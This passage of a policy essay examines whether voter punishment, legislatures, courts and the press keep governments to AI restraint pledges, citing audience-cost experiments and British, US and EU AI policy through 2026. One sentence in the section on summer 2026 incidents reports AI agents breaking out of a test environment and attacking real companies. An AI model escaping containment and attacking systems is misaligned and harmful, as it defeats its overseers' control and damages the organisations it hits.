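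AI experts may well disagree about whether a country should race, so a government might be unable to claim their support. The excuse would probably still work without it. When Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately in the follow-up survey, each reduced the audience cost of inconsistency, and intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

They did not give the same information to anyone whose president had been consistent, which makes the effect of the excuse harder to interpret. News that a war is in the national interest should make people more favourable to any president who fights it. If it would have raised approval of the consistent president from 53 to 63 per cent, the inconsistency cost would still have been 12 points, hidden by the greater popularity of the war. Whether the excuse reduces the inconsistency cost or makes the war more popular matters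 for theory, but probably not for a leader, who cares about overall approval. In the illustrative model, an alarming report about a rival can make breach attractive by reducing the penalty, A, or by increasing the gain from racing, G.

The experiment probably makes the excuse look stronger than it would be in practice. Respondents were told as fact that the president had received new information. A real government would have to persuade people that its intelligence was sound, and opposition politicians could accuse it of exaggerating. But the public could not easily check a claim about a secret foreign AI programme, and a government that wanted to race would have a strong incentive to believe the worst.

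The other excuse is a direct appeal to the national interest. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment between the 2016 American election and the inauguration. Respondents read about a leader, identified as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President", who made a threat and backed down. Trump and Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

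Citizens' reactions to a broken promise seem to depend largely on the circumstances. *To war or not to war* describes a Japanese experiment in which China had already seized territory, a fait accompli that Japan would have to reverse or accept. Several kinds of justification reduced the audience costs to the Japanese government of backing down. But the results suggest that appeals to economic development may work less well after a fait accompli than in milder disputes, and that leaders may find it harder to back down after a loss of territory than after other provocations.

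If the Japanese result carries over, a government would find restraint hardest to justify, and a breach easiest, just after a rival had made a dramatic advance.

If voters forgive a breach only when the rival is racing, the pledge amounts to a promise to hold back for as long as the rival does. A rival that sincerely wanted mutual restraint might be content with that. But voters respond to what they believe the rival is doing, so they could forgive a breach even when the rival had kept its own word.

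### Doing part of what was promised

Governments often replace a promised policy with a weaker one, for example by imposing sanctions after threatening force. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, points out that most research has instead studied leaders who make a threat and then do nothing. Lin-Greenberg treats substituting a weaker policy as a way to reduce audience costs.

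A government that had pledged to restrain AI could similarly replace the binding safety tests it promised with voluntary ones, or raise the size at which a model needs a licence until hardly any model needs one, and still say that it was regulating AI. Substituting a weaker measure might work better here than in a military crisis, because most people can tell sanctions from an invasion but few could tell whether a new licensing threshold made any difference.

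A rival's engineers could probably detect a gradual breach of the pledge, but the government's own voters would think it had more or less kept its word. Punishment by voters would then do little to protect the rival from such a breach.

### Party loyalty and views on the policy

A leader's own supporters may also punish a broken pledge. In an experiment by Evers and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump, and the public punished leaders of either party in much the same way. But the experiment concerned threats and took place before Trump had governed. A broken AI pledge might divide the parties more if one of them had opposed the pledge from the start.

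Partisans would then disagree about the policy itself, which may reduce the audience cost even if nobody is loyal to the leader. *Promises or policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) uses trade agreements to examine how much people care about consistency compared with getting the policy they want. Respondents with no firm opinion on free trade reacted strongly to the news that their leader had broken an agreement, while those who supported or opposed free trade reacted only mildly.

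Someone who favours tariffs is glad to have them even if they violate an agreement, and someone who opposes tariffs would have been annoyed anyway. This leaves the undecided to object to the broken promise itself. They may also be the people least likely to follow the news, although Tomz found that politically active citizens punished empty threats at least as readily as others did. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but active citizens may have had firmer opinions about trade than about the hypothetical invasion in Tomz's experiment.

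Trade is in some ways a better guide to AI than war is. Trade and AI both involve technical rules, companies with large stakes and breaches that take the form of regulations. If Chaudoin's result holds for AI, a government that breaks its pledge will lose more support as more people come to favour strict limits, but mainly because the new policy is unpopular, not because of the broken promise. A rival could then learn more from what voters want than from what their government has promised. If opinion changed, the promise would do little to restrain the government.

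### An experiment on an AI pledge

None of these experiments concerned AI, but the design of Levy and colleagues would not be hard to adapt. Respondents would read about a president deciding whether companies must pass safety tests before training the most powerful AI systems. The president would first either promise to require the tests or say nothing, and then either require them or let companies train the systems without them.

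The audience cost would be the difference in approval between a president who promised restraint and then let the companies go ahead, and one who let them go ahead without having said anything. The difference between the two silent presidents would be the approval lost because of the policy itself. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an audience cost of 12 points, the experiment would need about 270 people in each group. For 5 points it would need nearly 1,600, so a small study might easily miss a small penalty.

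Other groups could read that the president acted because a rival country was racing. The president who made no promise should sometimes give the same reason, so that researchers could tell whether the excuse made people forgive the broken promise or just made racing more popular. Researchers could also compare a claim by the president with a finding by independent inspectors. If only the inspectors' finding reduced the penalty, a rival that had kept its word could protect itself by letting inspectors in.

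In another version, the president could put off requiring the tests indefinitely instead of announcing that there would be none. This would test whether people overlook a delay. Levy and colleagues left out how the war turned out, but an AI experiment should include one version that ends in success and one that ends in an accident. The first would test the suspicion that voters forgive a broken promise if the result is good, and the second would show whether having made the promise increases the blame.

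Even a good experiment would probably overstate the penalty in one respect, because every respondent would have just read about the breach. If approval fell 12 points only among the quarter of voters who heard about the breach, the president's overall approval would fall 3 points.

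## How elections punish, or fail to punish, dropped AI commitments

A leader who breaks an AI pledge may lose approval without losing an election. Voters judge a government's whole record with one vote, and someone annoyed about AI may care more about wages or hospitals. Britain and the United States now provide some evidence on this, because successive British governments have failed to carry out an AI pledge and an American president has revoked one.

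### What voters want and what would change their vote

A poll on AI can measure whether people want regulation, how much it matters to them compared with other issues, or whether they would vote against a leader who promised it and did not deliver. Only the last bears directly on audience costs, and pollsters seem to ask about it least.

In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The share was 77 per cent among Democrats and 53 per cent among Republicans. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) reports that four in five Americans say the government should keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per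 cent too slowly.

British figures are higher still. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) cites three polls. In early 2025, 78 per cent thought the government should regulate AI technologies; in December 2025, 89 per cent wanted a new independent regulator; and in 2026, 85 per cent thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. Ritchie advocates regulation and picked these polls to make a case. But in a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, a similar 88 per cent said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

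Poll respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a statement about AI, and they show less concern when asked how much the issue matters to them. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres in a Marquette poll before the November 2026 elections, but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on AI, thinks AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important cause of the voters' revolt that month. In Britain, Ritchie concedes that AI is not yet the main thing voters raise with canvassers.

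None of these polls asked about a broken promise, so any estimate of the penalty is a guess, but it could be small. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of voters want regulation, a tenth of those would change their vote over it, and half of that tenth know about the broken pledge. That is 4 per cent of voters. If a third of them had been planning to vote for the governing party, it would lose 1.3 per cent of the electorate, and some of those people would have left over the lack of a law even if nobody had promised one.

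### Labour's promise of binding regulation

Britain is the clearest example so far of a government that neither kept nor openly dropped a restraint pledge. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised safe AI by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had outlined his plans in February 2024. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond) describes them as a statutory code that would make companies share their test data with the government, announce plans to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight.

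In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the British government's programme for Parliament, the government now said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Deniston and colleagues noted that the speech listed no AI bill and gave no detail of what the legislation would contain. A promise to seek legislation is harder to call broken than a promise to introduce it, because the party can always say that it is still trying.

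Nine days later Kyle said the government remained committed to legislation and would "shortly launch a consultation". Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, was still waiting for it more than a year later, when she wrote *The stakes are too high* (2025) for PoliticsHome. She had asked in Parliament when it would appear, and ministers had replied with a general statement about regulation that gave no date.

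The government had originally intended a narrow bill that would require companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, it postponed that bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Instead, Kyle planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright. This change let the government delay its pledge while appearing to expand it.

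The larger bill did not appear either. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reported that 20 months had passed with "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", and predicted that the next King's Speech would include nothing on an AI bill.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, without a general election. In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on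 unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Like Lincoln's reading of "invasion", Narayan's argument lets a government avoid admitting a breach by finding that it has already done what it promised.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and the prevention of misuse. He hoped to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), included a bill on cyber security and another £500 million for purposes ranging from testing frontier AI to protecting hospitals, but no bill to regulate the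 companies that build the most powerful models. At the start of December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the election, the manifesto promise was still unfulfilled, but the government could deny having broken it because it does not have to face the voters until 2029.

### What the delay cost Labour

Most of those who protested were politicians and campaigners. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList, a news site for party members, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and urged the party to deliver what it had promised the public. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed a similar statement by ControlAI, a non-profit group. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also describes frustration among members of the House of Lords, a critical report from Parliament's human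 rights committee and an open letter from the Labour MP Darren Jones. Another Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but according to Mondaq it was unlikely to get far without the government's support.

Hansen, on the left of the party, wrote in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that Labour had "soon abandoned" the pledge for the much weaker arrangements in a bill on regulation and growth. All of this embarrassed ministers, but there is little sign that it did them any further harm.

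AI probably played no significant part in the change of prime minister from Starmer to Burnham. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) described Burnham as taking office amid strained public services, cost-of-living pressures and low trust in politicians. The Financial Times, quoted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (The Week, 2026), said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him at the time. If anger over the missing bill had helped bring Starmer down, Burnham would have had a strong reason to introduce one quickly, and his minister would probably not have dismissed the idea three months later.

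One piece of contrary evidence is Ritchie's report that 2024 Labour voters who are now switching parties are more worried about AI than those who are staying. Some are going to Reform UK, on the right, and others to the Greens. They might be punishing Labour for its inaction on AI, but people who fear for their jobs and distrust big companies could be leaving for those reasons and also be worried about AI. The figures also do not show whether these voters had heard of the pledge.

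Labour may have dropped the bill because it could see that few voters were paying attention, so the ease with which it escaped punishment is weak evidence about more prominent pledges. Burnham did change course after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. The technology itself seems to have worried him, and he responded with a new international pledge that did not mention the old domestic one.

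### A successor who promised to break the pledge

US President Joe Biden made a public commitment on AI when he issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Trump campaigned against the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Trump had said he would revoke Biden's order, so revoking it cannot have carried an inconsistency cost, the part of an audience cost that comes from a leader breaking his word. He would have faced that cost if he had kept the order. Voters who liked the order could object to the policy but could not say he had misled them, and voters who wanted it gone had a reason to reward him. Biden had made the commitment but had not broken it, and he was no longer in office for voters to punish.

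A change of leader can reverse the effect of a domestic audience. In the illustrative model, a penalty of 12 was enough to make even an ambitious government keep its pledge, but that penalty falls on the leader who made the pledge. If the next leader has promised supporters the opposite, and would lose 2 by disappointing them, the audience adds 2 to the temptation to race. Trump could revoke the order because promising to do so had not stopped him from winning. His victory does not prove that voters wanted it revoked, since they were choosing a president on many grounds.

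Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued that states can punish a leader who breaks an agreement, rather than the leader's country, by refusing to cooperate until that leader is gone. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, because doing so restores cooperation. This should help democracies, where removing a leader is relatively easy.

The mechanism works poorly for AI restraint pledges. It requires voters to feel the loss of the cooperation that the breach ended, but few of them would notice the benefit of a rival slowing its own AI programme in return. Foreign governments that followed this rule would also not hold a new leader responsible for a predecessor's broken promise. Burnham did not personally make the promise that Starmer's government failed to keep, so they would have no grounds to distrust him over it, although he leads the same party and inherited the same manifesto.

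Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that states were more likely to violate an alliance after a new leader took power with the support of different social groups from those that had backed the previous leader. Democratic institutions weakened this effect. The two AI cases fit the first finding, though two cases are weak evidence. Trump relied on different voters from Biden and immediately revoked the pledge he inherited, while Burnham relied on much the same party as Starmer and left the pledge he inherited unfulfilled, as Starmer had.

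The American case does not fit the finding about democracies well. This is probably because an alliance is usually a treaty, often approved by a legislature, and has a foreign partner who will complain if it is broken. Biden's executive order had neither legislative approval nor a foreign partner, and the next president could revoke it with a signature. The form of the commitment may therefore do more than voters to protect a democracy's alliances when leaders change.

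Regular elections thus create the type shift problem, in which the government that must keep a pledge may not be the one that made it. A rival that needed an American pledge to last ten years would have to expect at least two presidential elections in that time. If only one party supported the pledge, and each party had an even chance of winning each election, that party would have a 25 per cent chance of winning both. A pledge that both parties supported would be much safer. The Annenberg figures suggest that most Republican voters would accept a pledge, but their party's candidate campaigned against one in 2024 and won.

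### Money and AI in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 congressional elections, two networks of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules. Public First wanted stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main committee.

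According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These win rates are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats with hardly any record on the subject. The money also went mostly to the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

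Their most direct clash was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. For politicians deciding whether to keep an AI pledge, his defeat was a warning that restraint can also be punished, and by people who follow the issue far more closely than most voters do.

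But the attack weakened the group's support among donors. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after his employees objected, and another major donor publicly distanced himself from the group. Campaign spending did not reliably secure politicians' loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

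By November, candidates could see that voters disliked the industry. The table lists six contests in which AI or data centres played a part. It draws on NDTV Profit; *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026); *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin); and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

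| Contest | Candidate | The part AI played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House primary, New York | Alex Bores (Democrat) | Wrote the state's AI law; the two networks spent $23 million on the race | Lost |
| House, Colorado's 8th District | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign | Won |
| House, Michigan's 7th District | William Lawrence (Democrat) | Opposed local data centres and called for a pause on AI development | Won |
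| Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham (Republican) | Pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million supporting her | Lost |
| Senate, Ohio | Sherrod Brown (Democrat) | Used voters' unease about data centres against the Republican incumbent | Won |
| Governor, Texas | Gina Hinojosa (Democrat) | Promised a moratorium on building data centres | Won |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With a swing that large, many of these candidates might have won whatever they had said about AI. Among the winners in the table, only Lawrence is on record as campaigning for a pause on AI development itself. Graham's opponent in South Carolina ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, which has little to do with restraining dangerous AI.

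### What the exit polls can and cannot show

Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts give the same total of 56 per cent for "AI and data centers" together. The difference matters because a voter can object to a noisy data centre without having any view on how companies should test their models.

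In a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons they gave. The most common was the environment, at 28 per cent, and 15 per cent mentioned the quality of life nearby. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. A government could satisfy most of these people by moving data centres elsewhere and running them on clean power, even if its companies kept training models as dangerous as before.

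Voters may also rate an issue as major without letting it decide their vote. They can call several issues crucial, and those who already disliked the Republicans may add data centres to their list of reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The August survey did find that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence of an effect, but it cannot establish which opinion came first.

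Even if the Republicans did lose seats because of AI, the loss was not an audience cost, because Trump had never promised to restrain AI. A rival can take mild reassurance about the direction of American policy from voters' hostility to the industry, but can infer little from it about whether the United States would keep a promise.

The result counts against one of the excuses that worked in experiments. Republicans had argued that the country must beat China in the AI race, but Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist quoted by Miller and colleagues, said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". This is one lobbyist's judgement after a heavy defeat, but it suggests that a president who dropped an AI pledge and blamed a foreign rival could not rely on voters to accept that excuse as readily as survey respondents accept excuses for changing course over a war.

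The closest case to a broken restraint pledge in these elections was in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, who had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott lost the election after Hinojosa told voters that the pause was "in name only".

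Abbott's case shows how voters can learn of a breach, since a watchdog found it and an opponent had a reason to publicise it and did. But the breach may not be why he lost. Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas, and Abbott's earlier enthusiasm for data centres could have hurt him as much as his failure to stop them. One test would be whether he did worse than Republicans on the same ballot who had made no such promise.

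### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change this?

Much of the evidence so far comes from a time when AI seemed less threatening. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies, and reports of attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada followed. Someone who believes voters punish dropped commitments could reply that Labour's delay did it little political harm only because most people weren't yet paying attention.

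Showing this would require asking the same question before and after the summer, which the polls above did not do. In the Annenberg survey in early 2026, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little. In November, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it. These figures come from different questions and different groups, all adults in the first case and people who voted in the second. The three British polls that Ritchie cites also used different questions, and all were conducted before Burnham took office.

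HR NEWS reported just before the November elections that voters still did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote, but exit polls a few days later suggest that it mattered to many people. Concern about AI probably rose over the year, as NDTV Profit reports. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the incidents, because data centres and electricity bills were also growing more contentious.

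British politics offers a rough test of whether prominent AI incidents make a government more afraid to break its AI pledges. Ritchie had predicted that every year until 2029 would bring an AI incident clearly more prominent to the public than Mythos, an Anthropic model that had uncovered thousands of security vulnerabilities. One of Ritchie's examples was a hack of a major public institution that only AI made possible, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was close to that description. The summer's incidents brought letters, a critical committee report and Sobel's bill, but in October Narayan still saw no need for legislation. After the November attack the prime minister spoke far more urgently but still did not offer the law his party had promised. If the public had become readier to punish a broken AI pledge, the government was not yet acting as though it feared that.

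American politicians will soon face a better test of whether voters punish dropped AI commitments, because the winners of the midterms have made their own promises. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the new majority would make AI a top priority and was working on comprehensive legislation. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told colleagues that they had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election and listed AI safety as one of three things to deliver. He also worried about "a perception that we haven't done anything". If they have done nothing by 2028, voters can judge many of the same people who made the promise.

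## Legislatures, courts and the press as guardians of a pledge

If Congress passes an AI law before 2028, the law may outlast the public's interest in it. Repealing it would require the consent of the House, the Senate and usually the president. Each is a veto player, a person or body whose consent is needed to change a law or policy. Veto players differ from audience costs in that they make a pledge harder to break rather than penalizing a breach.

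### Why an obstacle outlasts a leader

A moderate penalty and an imperfect obstacle can together restrain a government that neither would stop alone. In the illustrative model, an ambitious government gains 10 by racing, so a penalty of 5 does not stop it from breaking a pledge. Suppose it also needs the legislature's consent and has a 40 per cent chance of getting it. If voters punish only a successful repeal, the government will still try, because it loses nothing if it fails, but the rival faces a 40 per cent chance of a breach instead of a certain one. If voters punish failed attempts too, the government expects to gain 4 and lose 5, so it does not try.

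The next leader did not make the promise and may face no penalty for breaking it, but still has only a 40 per cent chance of repealing the law. Biden's executive order on AI had no such protection. Veto players also change, though seldom all at once. American voters choose only about a third of the Senate at each congressional election, and federal judges serve for life. Even so, the protection weakens with time. If each new Congress had an independent 40 per cent chance of agreeing to repeal, there would be a 64 per cent chance of repeal within two Congresses.

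A rival that needs a limit to last for many years should therefore care more about the obstacles to repealing it than about the penalties for breaking it. But a veto player who wants to race won't block a repeal, and a dramatic advance abroad could change several veto players' minds at once. Obstacles to repeal also don't prevent breaches that need nobody's consent, such as a failure to enforce the law. Public anger may be the only deterrent to those. The same obstacles make new laws hard to pass, which is partly why Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law.

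### Who tells the public about a breach

People can penalize a government for breaking a pledge only if they find out, and the government is unlikely to tell them. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 1998 that an opposition party can make a leader's threats more believable even if voters impose no audience cost. In Schultz's model, voters credit or blame both parties according to how a policy turns out. An opposition party therefore has little to gain by opposing a threat it expects to succeed, but it can gain by speaking out when it suspects a bluff. The opposition's support gives a foreign rival a second reason to believe the government.

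For a restraint pledge, the opposition's support may be worth even more, because the opposition may be the next government. If both main parties back a limit on AI, a rival learns something about whether later governments will keep it, as well as about the government making it. Well before the 2024 election, Beijing could see from the Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order that a Republican government was unlikely to keep it.

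Schultz's result depends on voters holding the opposition responsible for the positions it takes. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, dropped that assumption and asked when citizens could learn enough to punish a leader. *The Watchful Eye* (Slantchev 2004), a working paper, had set out the model. A leader and an opposition party both know whether a policy is good or bad. The leader continues or repeals it, and the opposition endorses or denounces it. The leader can also repress a dissenting opposition, though repression has a downside for the leader. Citizens see these actions and an imperfect report from a source outside politics, such as a free press, then decide whether to keep the leader.

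The results depend on how much repression costs:

- If it is cheap, the opposition endorses everything, and citizens learn nothing from its support.
- If it is very expensive, the opposition can say what it likes. It wants office whether the policy is good or bad, so citizens learn nothing from its criticism either.
- In between, the leader can credibly threaten to repress false accusations but not true ones. The opposition then tells the truth, and citizens can punish bad policies reliably.

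That middle range is narrow. In one numerical example, the cost of repression, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to lie between about 0.66 and 0.73. The range is wider for more important policies and narrower when citizens already lean strongly for or against the leader.

Democracies fall into the second case, so in this model they depend on the press. The better its reporting, the less often leaders persist with bad policies. In another example, where citizens are strongly biased towards the leader and the press is poor, bad policies always continue. Improving the reports by less than a fifth reduces that to a quarter of the time. The working paper concludes that democracies differ according to how well they protect the media.

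How much voters learn from an allegation of breach, or from silence, depends on the source. Suppose voters think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government is keeping its AI pledge. An allegation from an opposition party that would allege a breach in any case leaves that figure at 80. Now suppose a newspaper reports nine in ten real breaches and wrongly reports a breach one in ten times when there is none. Its allegation lowers the figure to 31 per cent, while its silence raises it to 97 per cent. If a controlled press reported only one breach in five and never raised a false alarm, its silence would raise the figure only to 83 per cent. A rival that reads the same newspapers can make the same inference, provided reporters can detect the breach.

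In Slantchev's model, citizens punish a leader for a policy they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew, not for inconsistency. If they would have wanted the government to race ahead on AI, a perfect press would reveal the broken pledge, and they would reward the government for breaking it.

In *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, Potter and Baum (2014) give opposition parties a larger role. They argue that electoral rules affect the number of major parties and that more parties mean more potential whistle-blowers, but that whistle-blowing works only if the public has access to mass media. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with both more parties and greater media access had more success with their threats. In an earlier article, they had pointed out that democracy and press freedom coincide so closely that scholars had overlooked what the press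 contributes.

These tests concerned threats, so they provide little direct evidence about promises to regulate. British politics fits only half of the argument, because more parties and a free press can make a breach known without making the public care. Sarah Olney, who belongs to one of the smaller parties, helped to publicise the missing AI consultation, but Labour suffered no visible harm.

### American states against Washington

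The American laws that come closest to restraining frontier AI, the most capable models, are state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these laws limits what companies may build, but a president cannot revoke them unilaterally.

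The federal government can override state laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to do this several times.

| Date | Attempt | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
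| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states and threatened their federal broadband money | In force, but it cannot itself repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress to override state laws on AI development | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI | The same sponsors introduced a different bill in July |
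| July 2026 | A proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that federal rules already displace some state AI laws | Proposed |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on transparency about risk, audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the strength of bipartisan support for AI regulation, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, with a central part in the defeat. Her main concerns were protecting children and musicians, so she was a veto player who guarded the frontier laws largely for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

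Concessions to the states make their frontier AI laws easier to preempt, because each one gives a possible opponent less reason to object. The March framework would have let states protect children and decide where to put data centres, while saying that they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also spares protections for minors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

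A federal law could also replace the state laws with something stricter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But those duties, like the freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Opponents could then have ended the rules by blocking a renewal, without having to pass a repeal.

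The midterms made wholesale preemption much less likely. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united Republican party would need 16 Democrats. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, proposed a federal "floor" that would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues write that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

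Congress declined to override state AI laws, but the courts could still do so. The FTC argues that some of these laws already conflict with federal regulation, and if judges agreed, those laws would fall without a new vote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A court that settled this dispute would decide who may remove a state's AI law, but not whether the law should stay.

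A state can abandon its own law before any court rules on it, as Colorado did. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's AI Act of 2024, which regulated the use of AI in important decisions. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Obstacles to federal action did not protect the original law, because the state itself broke the pledge. Voters also had little influence over Polis, since term limits barred him from running again in November.

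### How Europe postponed its own law

The European Union's AI Act is a firmer commitment than any of these, since it binds 27 countries and no single government can repeal it. It took more than three years to pass, from April 2021 to the summer of 2024, while postponing part of it took about eight months.

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, were mainly due to take effect in August 2026. When companies asked for a delay in July 2025, a European Commission spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock", Reuters reported. That November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, arguing that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

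Digital rights groups objected, as did Social Democrats and Greens in the European Parliament. Negotiations changed the proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus, but did not stop it. The Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law set fixed dates. These are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

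It is hard to see who would have punished the Commission for going back on its word. Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but it had voted for the delay. The next European Parliament election is in 2029, when both dates will have passed and the duties should be in force. The veto players did get something in return for their consent, and fixed dates will make a second postponement easier to recognise.

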